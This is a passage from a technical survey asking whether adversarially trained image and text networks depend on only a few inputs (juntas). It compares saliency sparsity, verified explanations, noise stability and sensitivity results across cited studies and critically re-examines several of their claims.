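Gaps in the data are a further reason for caution, because a one-layer network can then discard inputs that a suitable non-linear classifier could use robustly. In Nakkiran's first construction, every coordinate has a strength of only 0.02, so by the theorem, any non-zero weight shrinks on average when ε = 0.5. Yet a majority vote over the rounded coordinates is both accurate and robust.

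### Comparison with ℓ1 regularisation

Adding a penalty λ‖w‖₁ to the ordinary loss is a standard way to make a linear model use fewer inputs. Adversarial training also involves ‖w‖₁, but inside the loss function, so the two methods can remove different coordinates. Suppose a coordinate is independent of the others given the label and its weight is zero. With the ℓ1 penalty, the weight stays at zero if ḡ′|aᵢ| ≤ λ, where ḡ′ is now the average slope of the ordinary loss. ḡ′ falls as the model fits the data better, so even a strong coordinate's weight may stay at zero. With adversarial training, whether the weight stays at zero depends on how |aᵢ| compares with ε, not on how well the model already fits.

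Chalasani and colleagues compared the two methods using integrated gradients, which take the change in a model's output from a baseline input to the actual input and divide it among the input coordinates. In a one-layer network, coordinate i's share, called its attribution, is proportional to wᵢ times the change in xᵢ, so sparse weights give sparse attributions. They measured sparsity with the Gini index, which runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when a few coordinates receive most of the attribution.

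For logistic regression on two tabular datasets, adversarial training and the ℓ1 penalty gave similar results. On a mushroom dataset, both raised the Gini index, a measure of sparsity, by 0.06 compared with ordinary training and reduced accuracy by about 2.5%. On a spam email dataset, adversarial training raised the index by 0.17 and the ℓ1 penalty by 0.15, but adversarial training reduced accuracy more (0.9% against 0.1%). In deep image networks, adversarial training increased sparsity much more than the ℓ1 penalty did. An input can affect the output of a deep network along many paths, so penalising individual weights no longer directly limits how much the output depends on that input.

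### Two-layer networks and the input gradient

A network with a hidden layer has no single weight for each input, so we look at its input gradient instead. Lunk, Garreau and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks*, study networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units. Each unit computes a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant, and outputs the result if it is positive and zero otherwise. The labels are 0 and 1, and the network outputs a score f(x).

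Their starting point is a way to split the adversarial loss into two parts. Let the ordinary loss be |f(x) − y|, with scores between 0 and 1. If the label is 0, the adversary raises the score as far as she can, and if it is 1, she lowers it as far as she can. In both cases,

adversarial loss = ordinary loss + how far the adversary can move the score the wrong way

Lunk and colleagues average the second term over the data, divide by ε, and call the result a nonlocal total variation. Adversarial training with this loss therefore minimises the ordinary loss plus ε times this total variation.

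When ε is small, the score is nearly linear over the perturbations available to the adversary. An ℓ∞ adversary who shifts every coordinate by ε can change the score by about ε times the sum of the absolute partial derivatives, which is the ℓ1 norm of the input gradient. As ε tends to zero, the total variation approaches the average of this norm over the data. For an ℓ2 adversary, the limit uses the Euclidean norm instead, which does not favour gradients aligned with the coordinate axes.

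The theorem adds weight decay, a penalty of λ times half the sum of the squared weights. The number of training examples n and the number of hidden units tend to infinity, while ε and λ shrink to zero in a fixed limiting ratio α = λ/ε. They must shrink slowly enough. For example, there can be n hidden units with ε = λ = n^(−1/3), which gives ε = 0.01 for a million examples. Then some subsequence of the trained networks converges to a function that minimises

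average of ‖∇f(x)‖₁ + α · (complexity of f)

among all functions with the lowest possible ordinary loss. The complexity of f is the lowest weight-decay penalty at which a network of this type, possibly infinitely wide, can compute f. For a linear score w·x + b, the expression becomes ‖w‖₁ + α‖w‖₂. The first term favours weight vectors with many zeros.

The assumptions limit what the theorem tells us about networks in use:

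- Training must find a global minimum of the objective, or come very close to one.
- Weight decay must be of the same order as ε. If it is much stronger, the gradient penalty drops out of the limit, and the proof does not cover much weaker weight decay.
- The data must have a positive density throughout a bounded region. This excludes gaps between the classes.
- For most losses, including cross-entropy, which is the usual choice for classifiers, the objective is only a variant of adversarial training. It penalises how far the adversary can move the score instead of how much she can raise the loss.

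Lunk and colleagues expect similar results for more classes and for some deeper networks, but they have not proved them.

The requirement that ε tends to zero matters most for weakly predictive inputs. In the Gaussian example, the classifier uses the coordinates with mean 0.2 again once ε falls below 0.2, so the limit removes no coordinate that helps to predict the label. In this limit, the gradient penalty only affects the choice between functions with the same ordinary loss. Cross-entropy is strictly convex, so under the theorem's assumptions only one function can minimize it, and the penalty doesn't change the result. With the loss |f(x) − y|, optimal scores can differ only where both labels are equally likely.

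Lunk and colleagues illustrate the theory with two-dimensional data that include such an ambiguous region. Ordinary training produced a highly irregular decision boundary there, while adversarial training produced one with long stretches parallel to the axes. The theorem therefore describes a preference among equally good classifiers. At a fixed budget, the gradient penalty also trades off against accuracy, as in the Gaussian example. Lunk and colleagues found sparser gradients in deep image networks trained at fixed budgets.

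### Why sparse gradients do not make a junta

The average ℓ1 norm of the gradient is the same quantity as the total influence in Bouyrie's junta theorem for real-valued functions. But the theorem requires independent coordinates, and pixels aren't independent. Its bound would also usually exceed the number of pixels in an image.

The penalty itself is no lower for a score that uses the same coordinates at every input. Suppose one score rises only with x₁, at slope 1, for every input. A second score divides the inputs into 100 equally likely regions and, in region j, rises only with coordinate j, also at slope 1. If we ignore the transitions between regions, both gradients have a single non-zero entry at every input and an average ℓ1 norm of 1. The penalty is therefore the same for both scores, although the first is a 1-junta and the second depends on 100 coordinates.

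A penalty that favours juntas would have to combine each coordinate's effects across inputs. For example, we could sum the root mean square of each partial derivative over the data, which gives 1 for the first score and 10 for the second. The ℓ∞ adversary does not impose such a penalty, because it attacks each input separately and gains nothing from reusing the same coordinates.

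## Evidence from image models

Adversarial training with an ℓ∞ attack makes the saliency maps of image networks sparser, but a network with sparse maps is not necessarily a junta (a function that depends on only a few of its inputs). Experiments on which features remain after this training suggest that robust networks still combine pixels from across the whole image.

### Sparse on every input, yet far from a junta

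The address function described earlier takes 1,034 bits and uses ten address bits to select one of 1,024 data bits as its output. Only 11 bits determine the output on any one input, and we can calculate how sparse the function's saliency maps would be.

Each data bit is pivotal only when the address selects it, which has probability 1/1,024. Flipping an address bit selects a different data bit, which has the opposite value half of the time, so each address bit has an influence of ½. The total influence is therefore

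10 × ½ + 1,024 × 1/1,024 = 6

A saliency map that marked the pivotal bits would highlight 6 of the 1,034 bits on average and never more than 11. The function is also fairly stable under random noise. At δ = 0.01, its output changes 5.7% of the time, slightly less often than the majority function's.

No small junta approximates the address function well. A junta that omits even one address bit leaves two possible data bits to choose from, and it errs on at least a quarter of inputs. A junta that uses all ten address bits and m data bits does no better than chance when the selected data bit is missing, so its error is ½(1 − m/1,024). It therefore needs 932 coordinates to be right on 95% of inputs and 1,014 to be right on 99%. This is consistent with Friedgut's theorem, because at a total influence of 6 its bound is far above the function's 1,034 coordinates.

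If a network recognises a bird from the 1,000 pixels the bird covers, wherever it appears in a 224 by 224 pixel image, each saliency map highlights only 2% of the pixels. Over many photographs, however, the highlighted regions cover the frame.

### Input gradients

Lunk and colleagues tested their theory on deeper networks than it covers. They trained ResNet18, a standard image network, on CIFAR-10 with several ℓ∞ budgets and five random seeds per budget. For ImageNet, they used ResNet50 networks that other researchers had trained with various budgets. In both cases, a larger budget gave a smaller ℓ1 norm of the input gradient and a larger share of gradient components below each of several fixed thresholds. Even budgets that reduced accuracy only slightly had a clear effect.

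These two measures have a weakness, because both depend on the scale of the network's scores. If we halve every score, all the labels stay the same, but the ℓ1 norm halves and more components fall below any fixed threshold. Lunk and colleagues therefore also report the Hoyer sparsity, which does not depend on scale. For a gradient g with d components it is

(√d − ‖g‖₁/‖g‖₂) / (√d − 1)

This measure equals 1 if only one component is non-zero and 0 if all components have the same magnitude. It also rose with the training budget on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

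Even after this rise, the gradients in the networks tested here are still spread over most of the image. For networks with one hidden layer of 4,096 units, trained to tell frogs from ships, the Hoyer sparsity was about 0.12 after ordinary training and 0.20 after adversarial training. The variant of adversarial training that the theory describes gave 0.22. A gradient spread equally over 78% of its components and zero elsewhere would have a Hoyer sparsity of 0.12, and one spread over 65% would have 0.20. A vector of independent Gaussian noise has about 0.21.

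The same caution applies to the larger networks. A histogram shows that when ResNet50 is adversarially trained with perturbations of up to 1/255 of the brightness range, its gradient values are concentrated much more tightly around zero than after ordinary training. But very few are exactly zero, and Lunk and colleagues say the gradients are not strictly sparse.

In their control experiments on CIFAR-10, increasing weight decay without adversarial training did not make the networks more robust and barely changed the Hoyer sparsity. Training against an ℓ2 adversary affected robustness and the ℓ1 norm, but the Hoyer sparsity stayed about the same, falling slightly as the attack budget grew. The extra sparsity therefore seems to come from training against the ℓ∞ attack, which penalises the ℓ1 norm of the gradient, rather than from robustness itself.

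A sparse gradient map does not necessarily show the evidence for the right answer. For one photograph of a hummingbird, adversarial training also made the gradients of the scores for "goldfish" and "tennis ball" sparser and more structured.

### Attributions

The gradient describes only how the score responds to tiny changes. Chalasani and colleagues used integrated gradients, which also account for larger changes. For their image networks, the table shows the average rise in the Gini index of the attributions, relative to ordinary training, and the loss of accuracy on unperturbed images. The CIFAR-10 budget is one step on the 255-step brightness scale.

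| Dataset | Training | Rise in Gini index | Loss of accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Adversarial, ε = 0.3 | 0.06 | 0.8% |
| MNIST | ℓ1 penalty | 0.004 | 0.4% |
| Fashion-MNIST | Adversarial, ε = 0.1 | 0.06 | 4.7% |
| Fashion-MNIST | ℓ1 penalty | 0.008 | 3.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | Adversarial, ε = 1/255 | 0.081 | 0.57% |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ1 penalty | 0.022 | 1.51% |

DeepSHAP, another attribution method, gave similar increases of 0.06 on MNIST and 0.08 on Fashion-MNIST. Chalasani and colleagues describe the loss of accuracy as small, a description that is more accurate for MNIST and CIFAR-10 than for Fashion-MNIST.

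If a network divided its attribution equally among m of d pixels, the Gini index would be 1 − m/d. A rise of 0.06 would then mean that 6% of the pixels, or 47 of 784, no longer received attribution. On MNIST the index can be high even after ordinary training, because most of each image is black. If the baseline image is black too, a black pixel gets no attribution, even when the network relies on it being black. This is why Chalasani and colleagues compare rises in the index instead of its absolute level.

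They also measured global reliance, but only for their two tabular datasets, by averaging each feature's absolute attribution over the whole dataset. After adversarial training with ε = 0.1, the spam classifier had clearly fewer features with a noticeable average effect. Several features that influenced the ordinary mushroom classifier had almost no effect on the adversarially trained one. These classifiers are logistic regressions, so a feature with zero weight is irrelevant to every input. For a deep image network, we cannot infer from a high average Gini index whether the same pixels matter in every image.

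### Explanations with a proof

A formal explanation comes with a guarantee about one image. In *Better Verified Explanations with Applications to Incorrectness and Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2024) look for a set of pixels that, when held fixed, keeps the label the same even if the other pixels each change by up to 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1.

1. Rank the pixels by how much a change of 0.05 in each one alone could lower the network's score for its chosen label, starting with the least important.
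2. Ask a verifier whether the label is still safe if the adversary may also change the next pixel.
3. If the verifier proves that it is, leave that pixel free. Otherwise, hold it fixed.
4. When no pixels remain, the fixed ones form the explanation.

Faster versions of the method test pixels in batches. Removing any single pixel from the finished explanation would break the guarantee, but testing the pixels in a different order might have produced a smaller set.

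Wu and colleagues applied this to a small MNIST network with two hidden layers of ten units each. Adversarial training lowered its accuracy from 93.8% to 92.9% on ordinary images, but raised it from 23.7% to 82.7% on attacked images created by attacking a different network. The table gives the average number of pixels, out of 784, in an explanation.

| Images | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
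|---|---|---|
| Original, correctly classified | 177 | 128 |
| Original, misclassified | 399 | 311 |
| Attacked, correctly classified | 466 | 299 |
| Attacked, misclassified | 562 | 536 |

The averages leave out images that keep their label under any change of up to 0.05 in every pixel and therefore need no fixed pixels. Among the correctly classified originals, the share of such images rose from 4% to 52.3% after adversarial training. If they are counted as needing zero pixels, the averages in the first row become about 170 and 61. The published averages of 177 and 128 also cover different sets of images, since the second leaves out about half of the digits.

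Wu and colleagues suggest that the adversarially trained network pays attention to fewer but indispensable pixels. But a larger safety margin can also make an explanation smaller. Consider a classifier that adds up all 784 pixels of an image and compares the sum with a threshold, where no pixel is close to black or white. An adversary who may change m pixels by 0.05 each can move the sum by 0.05m. If the sum is 30.35 above the threshold, the explanation needs 177 fixed pixels. If it is 32.8 above, the explanation needs only 128. The whole reduction comes from an 8% larger margin, and the classifier still weights every pixel equally. Similarly, an empty explanation shows that the network is robust on that image, not that it ignores the pixels.

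These explanations do provide evidence about global reliance, but in the opposite direction. If a network ignored a pixel on every input, changing that pixel could never affect the label, so the method would leave it free. The network must therefore depend on every pixel in an explanation for at least some inputs. For attacked images that the adversarially trained network misclassified, the average explanation had 536.4 pixels, so at least one had 537 or more. The network thus depends on at least 68% of its 784 pixels. This assumes that the verifier returned a result for every query, because the method also holds a pixel fixed when the verifier's result is inconclusive. The bound concerns exact dependence, so the network might still be close to a smaller junta on ordinary digits.

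### Small subsets that satisfy ordinary networks

Networks can give confident answers from very few pixels even without adversarial training. In *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020) started with complete CIFAR-10 images and repeatedly masked the pixel whose removal left the network most confident in its original prediction. They stopped when 5% of the pixels, about 51 of 1,024, remained. The networks were trained only on complete images.

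| Network | Complete images | 5% of pixels, selected | 5% of pixels, random |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet20 | 92.5% | 92.5% | 10.0% |
| ResNet18 | 95.2% | 94.8% | 10.1% |
| VGG16 | 93.7% | 93.3% | 10.0% |

Four people who looked at the selected pixels identified only 19% of the images correctly. On ImageNet, Inception v3 needed an average of 9.1% of an image to reach 90% confidence, and those pixels often lay near the border, outside the object. In a picture of a pizza, the pixels lay on the plate and the table.

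These results show that ordinary training can produce classifiers that appear to rely on only a few pixels, much as adversarial training might. A small sufficient subset is therefore not a sign of robustness. It is also a weaker property than the guarantee of Wu and colleagues, because it shows only that the label stays the same when the other pixels take one particular value. An adversary could choose other values that change the label.

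The difference between the two definitions also explains why Carter and colleagues found smaller subsets for misclassified images than for correctly classified ones, while Wu and colleagues found larger explanations for misclassified images. A wrong answer may rest on a few misleading pixels, which makes the sufficient subset small, and still be easy to overturn by slightly changing the other pixels, which makes the formal explanation large.

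Carter and colleagues then trained new networks on the selected pixels alone, and these were nearly as accurate as networks trained on complete images. The researchers conclude that the subsets contain real statistical signals about the classes. But the selection procedure uses the first network's prediction, so the positions of the selected pixels may reveal that prediction. In one of their results, ResNet20 reached 92.5% accuracy on complete images but 94.9% on the 5% subsets that ResNet18 had selected, which is close to ResNet18's own accuracy. The subsets contain no information about the photograph that the complete image lacks, so ResNet20 was probably learning to infer ResNet18's prediction.

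Random subsets avoid this problem. Networks trained and tested on a random 5% of each CIFAR-10 image's pixels (51 pixels) reached 50% to 54% accuracy, compared with 10% for guessing. The images are therefore redundant enough for a few scattered pixels to be informative, though much less informative than the whole image.

Carter and colleagues selected the pixels separately for each image, so these results do not show that the networks are juntas. Testing whether a network is close to a junta would require keeping the same pixels in every image. They also plotted how often each pixel position appeared in the selected subsets, but such plots depend on the selection method. For ResNet20, a concentration along the bottom edge was caused by how the program broke ties. A faster method, applied to the same dataset, found different subsets near the edges. One image can have many sufficient subsets,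 so finding one does not show that the network ignores the other pixels.

They found that an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network could also classify images confidently from pixels that make no sense to people. For this network, they show only example images and give no average pixel-subset size to compare with ordinary networks.

Other methods of making networks more reliable enlarged the sufficient subsets of pixels. One was to erase each pixel with probability 0.2 during both training and testing. This lowered accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 images by 1 to 3 percentage points but raised it by 5 to 6 points on images with blur, noise and similar corruptions. Spreading the decision over many pixels helps when some of them may be missing, as it does against an ℓ0 adversary. Another method was to average several independently trained networks, which also improved accuracy. Carter and colleagues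 suggest that the subsets grew because the average requires evidence for several different detectors at once.

### The features that remain

A network can stop using some features and still use every input coordinate. According to Chalasani and colleagues, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) argue in *Adversarial examples are not bugs, they are features* that ordinarily trained networks rely on features that predict the label well but that an adversary can reverse with a small perturbation. The weak coordinates in the Gaussian examples are features of this kind. In a photograph, however, such a feature may be a faint texture that covers the whole image. A network that stops using the texture may still use every pixel to detect something else, such as an outline.

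*The shape and simplicity biases of adversarially robust ImageNet-trained CNNs* (Chen, Agarwal and Nguyen, 2020) found a shift of this kind. It compared three standard ImageNet networks with adversarially trained versions of the same architectures. The adversarial training used perturbations with an ℓ2 norm of at most 3, so the ℓ∞ explanation for sparse gradients does not apply to these networks.

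To test whether a network relies on shape or texture, the researchers used images in which the two conflict, such as a cat's outline filled with elephant skin. They counted only the images that a network assigned to one of the two classes, which left between 669 and 877 of 1,200 images. Each cell in the table gives the standard network's figure, then the robust network's.

| | AlexNet | GoogLeNet | ResNet-50 |
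|---|---|---|---|
| Chooses shape over texture | 26%, 65% | 25%, 66% | 22%, 70% |
| Accuracy on ImageNet | 57%, 40% | 70%, 44% | 76%, 58% |
| Accuracy under ℓ2 attack | 0.2%, 22% | 0.1%, 31% | 0.4%, 36% |
| Accuracy on scrambled images | 35%, 17% | 50%, 31% | 58%, 34% |
| Accuracy on silhouettes | 8%, 9% | 10%, 24% | 4%, 22% |
| Accuracy on corrupted images | 35%, 45% | 58%, 39% | 57%, 49% |

The last three rows cover only images that both networks classify correctly in their original form. To scramble an image, Chen and colleagues cut it into a grid of square patches and rearranged them at random. This keeps the same pixel values but destroys the large-scale shapes. The robust networks lost much more accuracy than the standard ones, which suggests that the robust networks depend more on how distant parts of an image fit together. A classifier that used only a small patch could not detect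 such relationships.

Despite their preference for shape, the robust networks did better on only some kinds of unusual images. All three improved on silhouettes, though AlexNet only slightly. On images whose textures the experimenters had replaced with random artistic styles, AlexNet and ResNet-50 improved, but GoogLeNet's accuracy fell from 13.7% to 12.5%. Only AlexNet improved on corrupted images, so robustness to small adversarial changes did not guarantee robustness to ordinary blur and noise.

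Chen and colleagues report that individual units in robust networks tended to respond to smoother patterns, to lower-level features such as colours and textures, and to fewer kinds of input than those in standard networks. This is compatible with the preference for shape, because a network can recognise an outline by combining many units that each detect something simple. Units that respond to textures were also useful for classifying images by shape.

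The evidence for smoothness comes partly from the networks' filters, the small grids of weights that a network slides across an image. Total variation measures how much neighbouring weights differ. From the standard to the robust network, its average fell from 110 to 64 in AlexNet and from 37 to 23 in GoogLeNet, but rose slightly from 18 to 20 in ResNet-50. Total variation also falls if all the weights shrink in proportion, so these figures do not measure smoothness alone. In AlexNet, adding Gaussian noise to the images made the first layer's outputs more irregular in the standard network but hardly affected them in the robust one, which supports the smoothness interpretation.

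Smooth filters differ from sparse ones. A filter that gives every pixel in its grid the same weight is perfectly smooth, while a filter with a single non-zero weight is sparse but changes abruptly around that pixel. Smooth filters suppress noise by averaging over many neighbouring pixels, so smoothness is a kind of simplicity that spreads the computation over more coordinates.

Chen and colleagues also point to work in which researchers used robust ImageNet networks to synthesise images by adjusting pixels. Such methods typically follow the network's input gradient, which is always zero for a pixel the network ignores. If a robust network depended on only a small fixed set of pixels, its gradient could guide changes only to those pixels.

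## Evidence from text models

The most direct claim that modern networks behave like juntas comes from *Noise Stability of Transformer Models* (Haris, Zhang and Yoshida, 2026), which reports that a few tokens have most of the influence on the output of several well-known language models. But functions far from any small junta can show the same pattern, and nobody had trained these models to resist attacks. The defences that make text classifiers provably robust spread the decision over many words.

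### Tokens as coordinates

A language model splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each one by a list of numbers called its embedding. The natural coordinate is the token position, which can hold any of thousands of tokens. A k-junta is still a function that depends on only k fixed positions.

An attacker who replaces a few words is an ℓ0 adversary, because she changes few positions but can change each one completely. She usually has less freedom than an attacker who changes pixels, since the new text should keep its meaning or at least read naturally. If we instead treat every number in the embeddings as a coordinate, shifting them all slightly is an ℓ2 or ℓ∞ attack, but a shifted embedding usually matches no token, so nobody could type the attacked text.

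Fixed positions mean less in a text than in a photograph, because adding one word at the start shifts every other word. A classifier that only checks whether a review contains the word "terrible" depends on every position, because the word could appear anywhere, even though a single word can decide the label.

### Influence per token

Haris and colleagues measured the geometric influence of each token position, which is the average size of the output's derivative with respect to that token's embedding. They tested GPT-2, Gemma and RoBERTa on sequences of 256 tokens. Only about 5 to 10 tokens each had at least a tenth of the total influence. The first and last positions consistently had the most influence, and every token had some.

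Haris and colleagues compare this count with the bound in Friedgut's junta theorem, which is exponential in the total influence I divided by the permitted error ε. With ε set to 0.1·I and the hidden constant set to 1, the bound is 2^10, or 1,024 tokens. They conclude that the models are much more concentrated than the theorem predicts.

The comparison does not support this conclusion. At most ten tokens can each have a tenth of the total influence, so every function passes this test, including parity and majority. Here the count must be below ten, because ten such tokens would account for all the influence, and the other 246 tokens each have some. The bound of 1,024 is also larger than the 256 tokens in the text, and it limits the size of an approximating junta, not the number of influential coordinates.

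Even without the theorem, the count shows that influence is concentrated. Five tokens each have at least a tenth of the total influence, so together they have at least half. If all 256 tokens had equal influence, each would have about 0.4%. Geometric influence is also averaged over inputs, so it is better evidence of global reliance than a saliency map for one text.

Concentrated influence makes some functions, but not all, close to a junta. For example, suppose a halfspace has 256 independent Gaussian coordinates, five of which each have a tenth of the influence, while the others share the remaining half equally. Those five coordinates alone predict the halfspace's label on about 96% of inputs.

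The address function uses some of its input bits to select another bit as its output. With eight address bits and 256 data bits, its total influence is 5. Each address bit has a tenth of that, and each data bit has a small share. The language models show the same pattern, yet a function that depends only on the eight address bits matches the address function on just half of inputs. To match it on 95% of inputs, a function must depend on at least 239 of the 264 bits.

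Transformers, the type of network behind all three models, are well suited to this kind of selection. Their attention layers compute each output position as a weighted average of the input positions, with weights that depend on the text. Haris and colleagues proved that in a randomly initialised attention layer with very long embeddings, nearly all of the weight falls on a single input position. Each output then relies almost entirely on one token, which can differ from text to text. The proof does not cover trained layers.

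The first and last positions may dominate for reasons that have little to do with the content of the text. GPT-2 predicts the next token from the last position, so that position should matter. Haris and colleagues link the first position to "attention sinks", a pattern other researchers have found in language models, in which the earliest tokens receive a large share of the attention. A derivative also describes only tiny changes to an embedding, so it may not predict well what happens when an attacker replaces the whole word.

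### From stability to low degree

Haris and colleagues propose noise stability as a better measure of simplicity than total influence. They define the noise stability of a function f of Gaussian inputs as the average of f(X)f(Y), where Y is a noisy copy of X with correlation ρ in every coordinate. In their first lemma, they prove that a very stable function has little weight on its high-degree Hermite parts.

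We can derive the lemma in a few lines. Scale f so that its average square is 1, and let w be the weight on degrees T and above. Noise multiplies the part of degree k by ρ^k, so the lower degrees contribute at most 1 − w to the stability and the higher ones at most ρ^T·w. If the stability is at least 1 − δ, then

w ≤ δ / (1 − ρ^T)

The right-hand side is at most ε when ρ^T ≤ 1 − δ/ε, which means

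T ≥ log(1 − δ/ε) / log ρ

Both logarithms are negative, so the bound is positive. The appendix has the correct formula, but the lemma in the main text uses a logarithm to base 1/ρ instead, which reverses the sign. With δ = 0.01, ε = 0.05 and ρ = 0.9, the correct bound is 2.1, so at most 5% of the weight lies on degrees 3 and above. The bound printed in the main text is −2.1, which would allow T = 0 and imply that all the degrees together have at most 5% of the weight.

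Haris and colleagues then compared two upper bounds on the weight at degrees 15 and above, one from total influence and the other from noise stability.

| Model | Bound from noise stability | Bound from total influence |
|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 0.02 | 0.19 |
| Gemma | 0.0157 | 0.043 |
| BERT | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| GPT-2 | 0.0005 | 0.003 |

The bound from noise stability is tighter for every model, but both columns only bound the true weight. The bounds also count the constant part of the output, which does not depend on the text. If the last column is the total influence divided by 15, as the standard inequality suggests, then GPT-2's total influence is at most 0.045 of its average squared output. Since variance never exceeds total influence, at least 95% of the weight is then on the constant, which makes a small tail much less impressive.

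Low degree would not show that a model relies on few tokens in any case. The sign of one Gaussian coordinate and the sign of the sum of all the coordinates have the same noise stability, although their geometric influences differ. Noise stability may be a better guide to degree than total influence, but it is worse for detecting the junta-like dependence that Haris and colleagues wanted to explain.

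### Rewarding stability during training

Haris and colleagues also added a reward for noise stability to the training loss. At each step, they make a noisy copy of the text by keeping each token with probability (1 + ρ)/2 and otherwise drawing a new one at random. For each possible answer, they multiply the probabilities the model gives it on the two texts, then add up the products and reward a high total. This favours confident answers as well as stable ones. For example, a model that always gives 113 answers equal probability is perfectly stable but scores only 1/113.

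The reward sped up training. On addition modulo 113, a small transformer needed about 3,300 iterations instead of 4,500 before its accuracy on new examples suddenly rose. Haris and colleagues call this a 36% acceleration because 4,500 is about 36% more than 3,300, but the number of iterations fell by 27%. On WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles, the model reached 70% accuracy at predicting the next token after 1,000 iterations instead of 4,000, a fall of 75%.

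The language experiment was tiny. Its models had four layers, embeddings of 30 numbers and a vocabulary of 500 tokens, and they trained on 1,000 sequences of 20 tokens each. Haris and colleagues did not attack the models or measure how many tokens they used, so the experiment is evidence about training speed and stability under random noise, not about adversarial robustness.

### Low sensitivity in transformers

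Earlier work on transformers used total influence, usually under the name "average sensitivity". *Simplicity Bias in Transformers and their Ability to Learn Sparse Boolean Functions* (Bhattamishra, Patel and colleagues, 2022) compared transformers with LSTMs, an older type of network that reads a text one token at a time. When both were trained on 1,000 random 40-bit strings with random labels, the transformers learned functions of lower sensitivity than the LSTMs did.

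The difference was clearest on parity. Given 30,000 examples of the parity of four fixed bits out of 40, transformers learned the rule and applied it to new strings, even when 5% to 20% of the training labels were wrong. LSTMs fitted the training examples perfectly but stayed near 50% accuracy on new ones. On the parity of all 40 bits, however, LSTMs succeeded and transformers failed.

Transformers' preference for low sensitivity is hardly evidence that they prefer juntas, functions that depend on only a few inputs. The four-bit parity is a 4-junta with a total influence of 4, but majority on 39 bits has a total influence of about 5 and depends on every bit. Bhattamishra and colleagues deny that the preference directly explains transformers' success on sparse functions. On two datasets of film reviews, they also did not find that transformers settled on less sensitive functions than LSTMs.

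Hahn and Rofin (2024), in *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?*, explain the difficulty of parity through the network's weights. They measure sharpness, the average squared change in the output when the weights move slightly in a random direction. For a sufficiently wide transformer that computes a ±1-valued function of n bits, they proved that as n grows, the sharpness is at least about

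total influence / n

This ratio is 1 for parity, so on long inputs even a tiny change to the weights ruins the answer, and training is unlikely to find such weights. The ratio is about 0.8/√n for majority and 1/n for a dictator. Both tend to zero as n grows, so the theorem gives no reason to expect either function to be hard to learn.

Their experiments agreed with the theory. They trained transformers on strings of 4 to 30 bits, ten times for each function and length. The sharpness for parity rose steadily with length. For majority, a dictator function and the average of the bits, it was orders of magnitude lower and hardly rose. Parity and majority both use every bit, so the transformers' bias against parity does not extend to every function that does. The theory concerns very long inputs, and it describes which weights are fragile, not how training proceeds.

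Parity also becomes easy if the transformer outputs the running parity after each bit. Each step then depends on only two values, the previous parity and the next bit. The sharpness stayed low even for strings of about 300 bits. A chain of two-input steps can therefore produce an answer that changes whenever any single bit flips.

*Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions* (2026) proves a related bias for randomly initialised transformers. On sufficiently long inputs, such a transformer almost surely has some strings on which flipping any single bit leaves the output unchanged. Majority has many such strings, but a dictator has none, because flipping its one relevant bit always changes the output. The theorem therefore counts against the dictator, which is the simplest junta, but not against majority. It predicts that transformers cannot learn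 a dictator, yet in the experiments they learned it at practical input lengths.

Low sensitivity can also be a disadvantage. In *Trapped by simplicity*, Peters, Zambianco and colleagues (2026) trained networks on inputs with random errors and tested them on clean ones. Transformers learned some sparse parities and majorities that LSTMs failed to learn. But the paper argues that transformers' preference for low sensitivity makes them less able to learn Boolean functions from noisy inputs.

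For example, suppose a function returns +1 if three bits are all +1 and −1 otherwise, and noise flips each bit with probability 0.25. When the noisy bits are all +1, the original bits were all +1 only 42% of the time, so the best guess is always −1. A network that fits the noisy data with the simplest adequate function therefore learns a constant. If the function is instead the parity of the three bits, the best guess is the parity of the noisy bits, which is the same rule as the original function.

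The link between sensitivity and robustness is so far only a correlation. According to *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration* (2025), Vasudeva and colleagues extended sensitivity beyond Boolean functions and found that lower sensitivity is correlated with better robustness. This finding is consistent with models either relying on few tokens or averaging over many.

### How much sensitivity language tasks require

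A model's sensitivity also depends on its task. Hahn, Jurafsky and Futrell (2021), in *Sensitivity as a Complexity Measure for Sequence Classification Tasks*, adapted the idea to text, where words are far from independent. They divide a text x into separate groups of words P₁, …, P_k, redraw one group at a time with a language model that sees the rest, and measure how much the label varies. The block sensitivity is the largest total over all possible divisions:

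bs(f, x) = max Σ Var( f | the words outside Pᵢ stay fixed )

One review describes a film as "gorgeous, witty, seductive". The estimated sensitivity to "seductive" was zero because every sampled replacement was compatible with praise. The word is redundant, since the other two adjectives already reveal the reviewer's opinion. In the phrase "painfully funny", "funny" could plausibly be replaced with "bleak" or "beautiful", and the sensitivity to it was 0.58.

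Hahn and colleagues also proved that block sensitivity stays below a fixed limit, however long the text, for a classifier that averages a feature of each word and then applies a smooth function to the average. Such a classifier uses every word, so low block sensitivity does not imply that a classifier is a junta.

Low block sensitivity does not imply robustness either. If every coordinate is a copy of one fair bit, then the dictator, majority and parity functions all have a block sensitivity of 1, because only redrawing the whole string can change it. An attacker could also write implausible text, such as "boring, witty, seductive".

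"Sensitivity as a Complexity Measure for Sequence Classification Tasks" estimates the sensitivity of 15 language tasks, meaning how many separate parts of a text can each be changed to change the correct label. Sensitivity was higher for the tasks in GLUE than for simple text classification. GLUE is a collection of harder tests that includes deciding whether one sentence implies another. A model that does well on these harder tasks has to respond to changes in many parts of the text.

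### A few words can be enough for an answer

As with images, ordinary text models often keep their answer when most of the input is missing. *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult* (2018) removes unimportant words one at a time, as long as the prediction stays the same. In sentiment analysis, quiz questions and tasks that compare two texts, the models kept their predictions on the shortened texts, while people's accuracy fell.

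The paper attributes the unchanged labels on shortened texts to overconfidence and to sensitivity to small changes, which are defects and not signs of robustness. The surviving words also differ from text to text, so they do not show that the model is a junta, which would depend on the same few inputs every time. An unchanged label is also weak evidence of which words a two-label sentiment classifier relied on, because the classifier must choose a label even for an empty review. The paper proposes training models to be uncertain about shortened texts, so that a few isolated words are not enough for a confident answer.

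### Voting over masked copies

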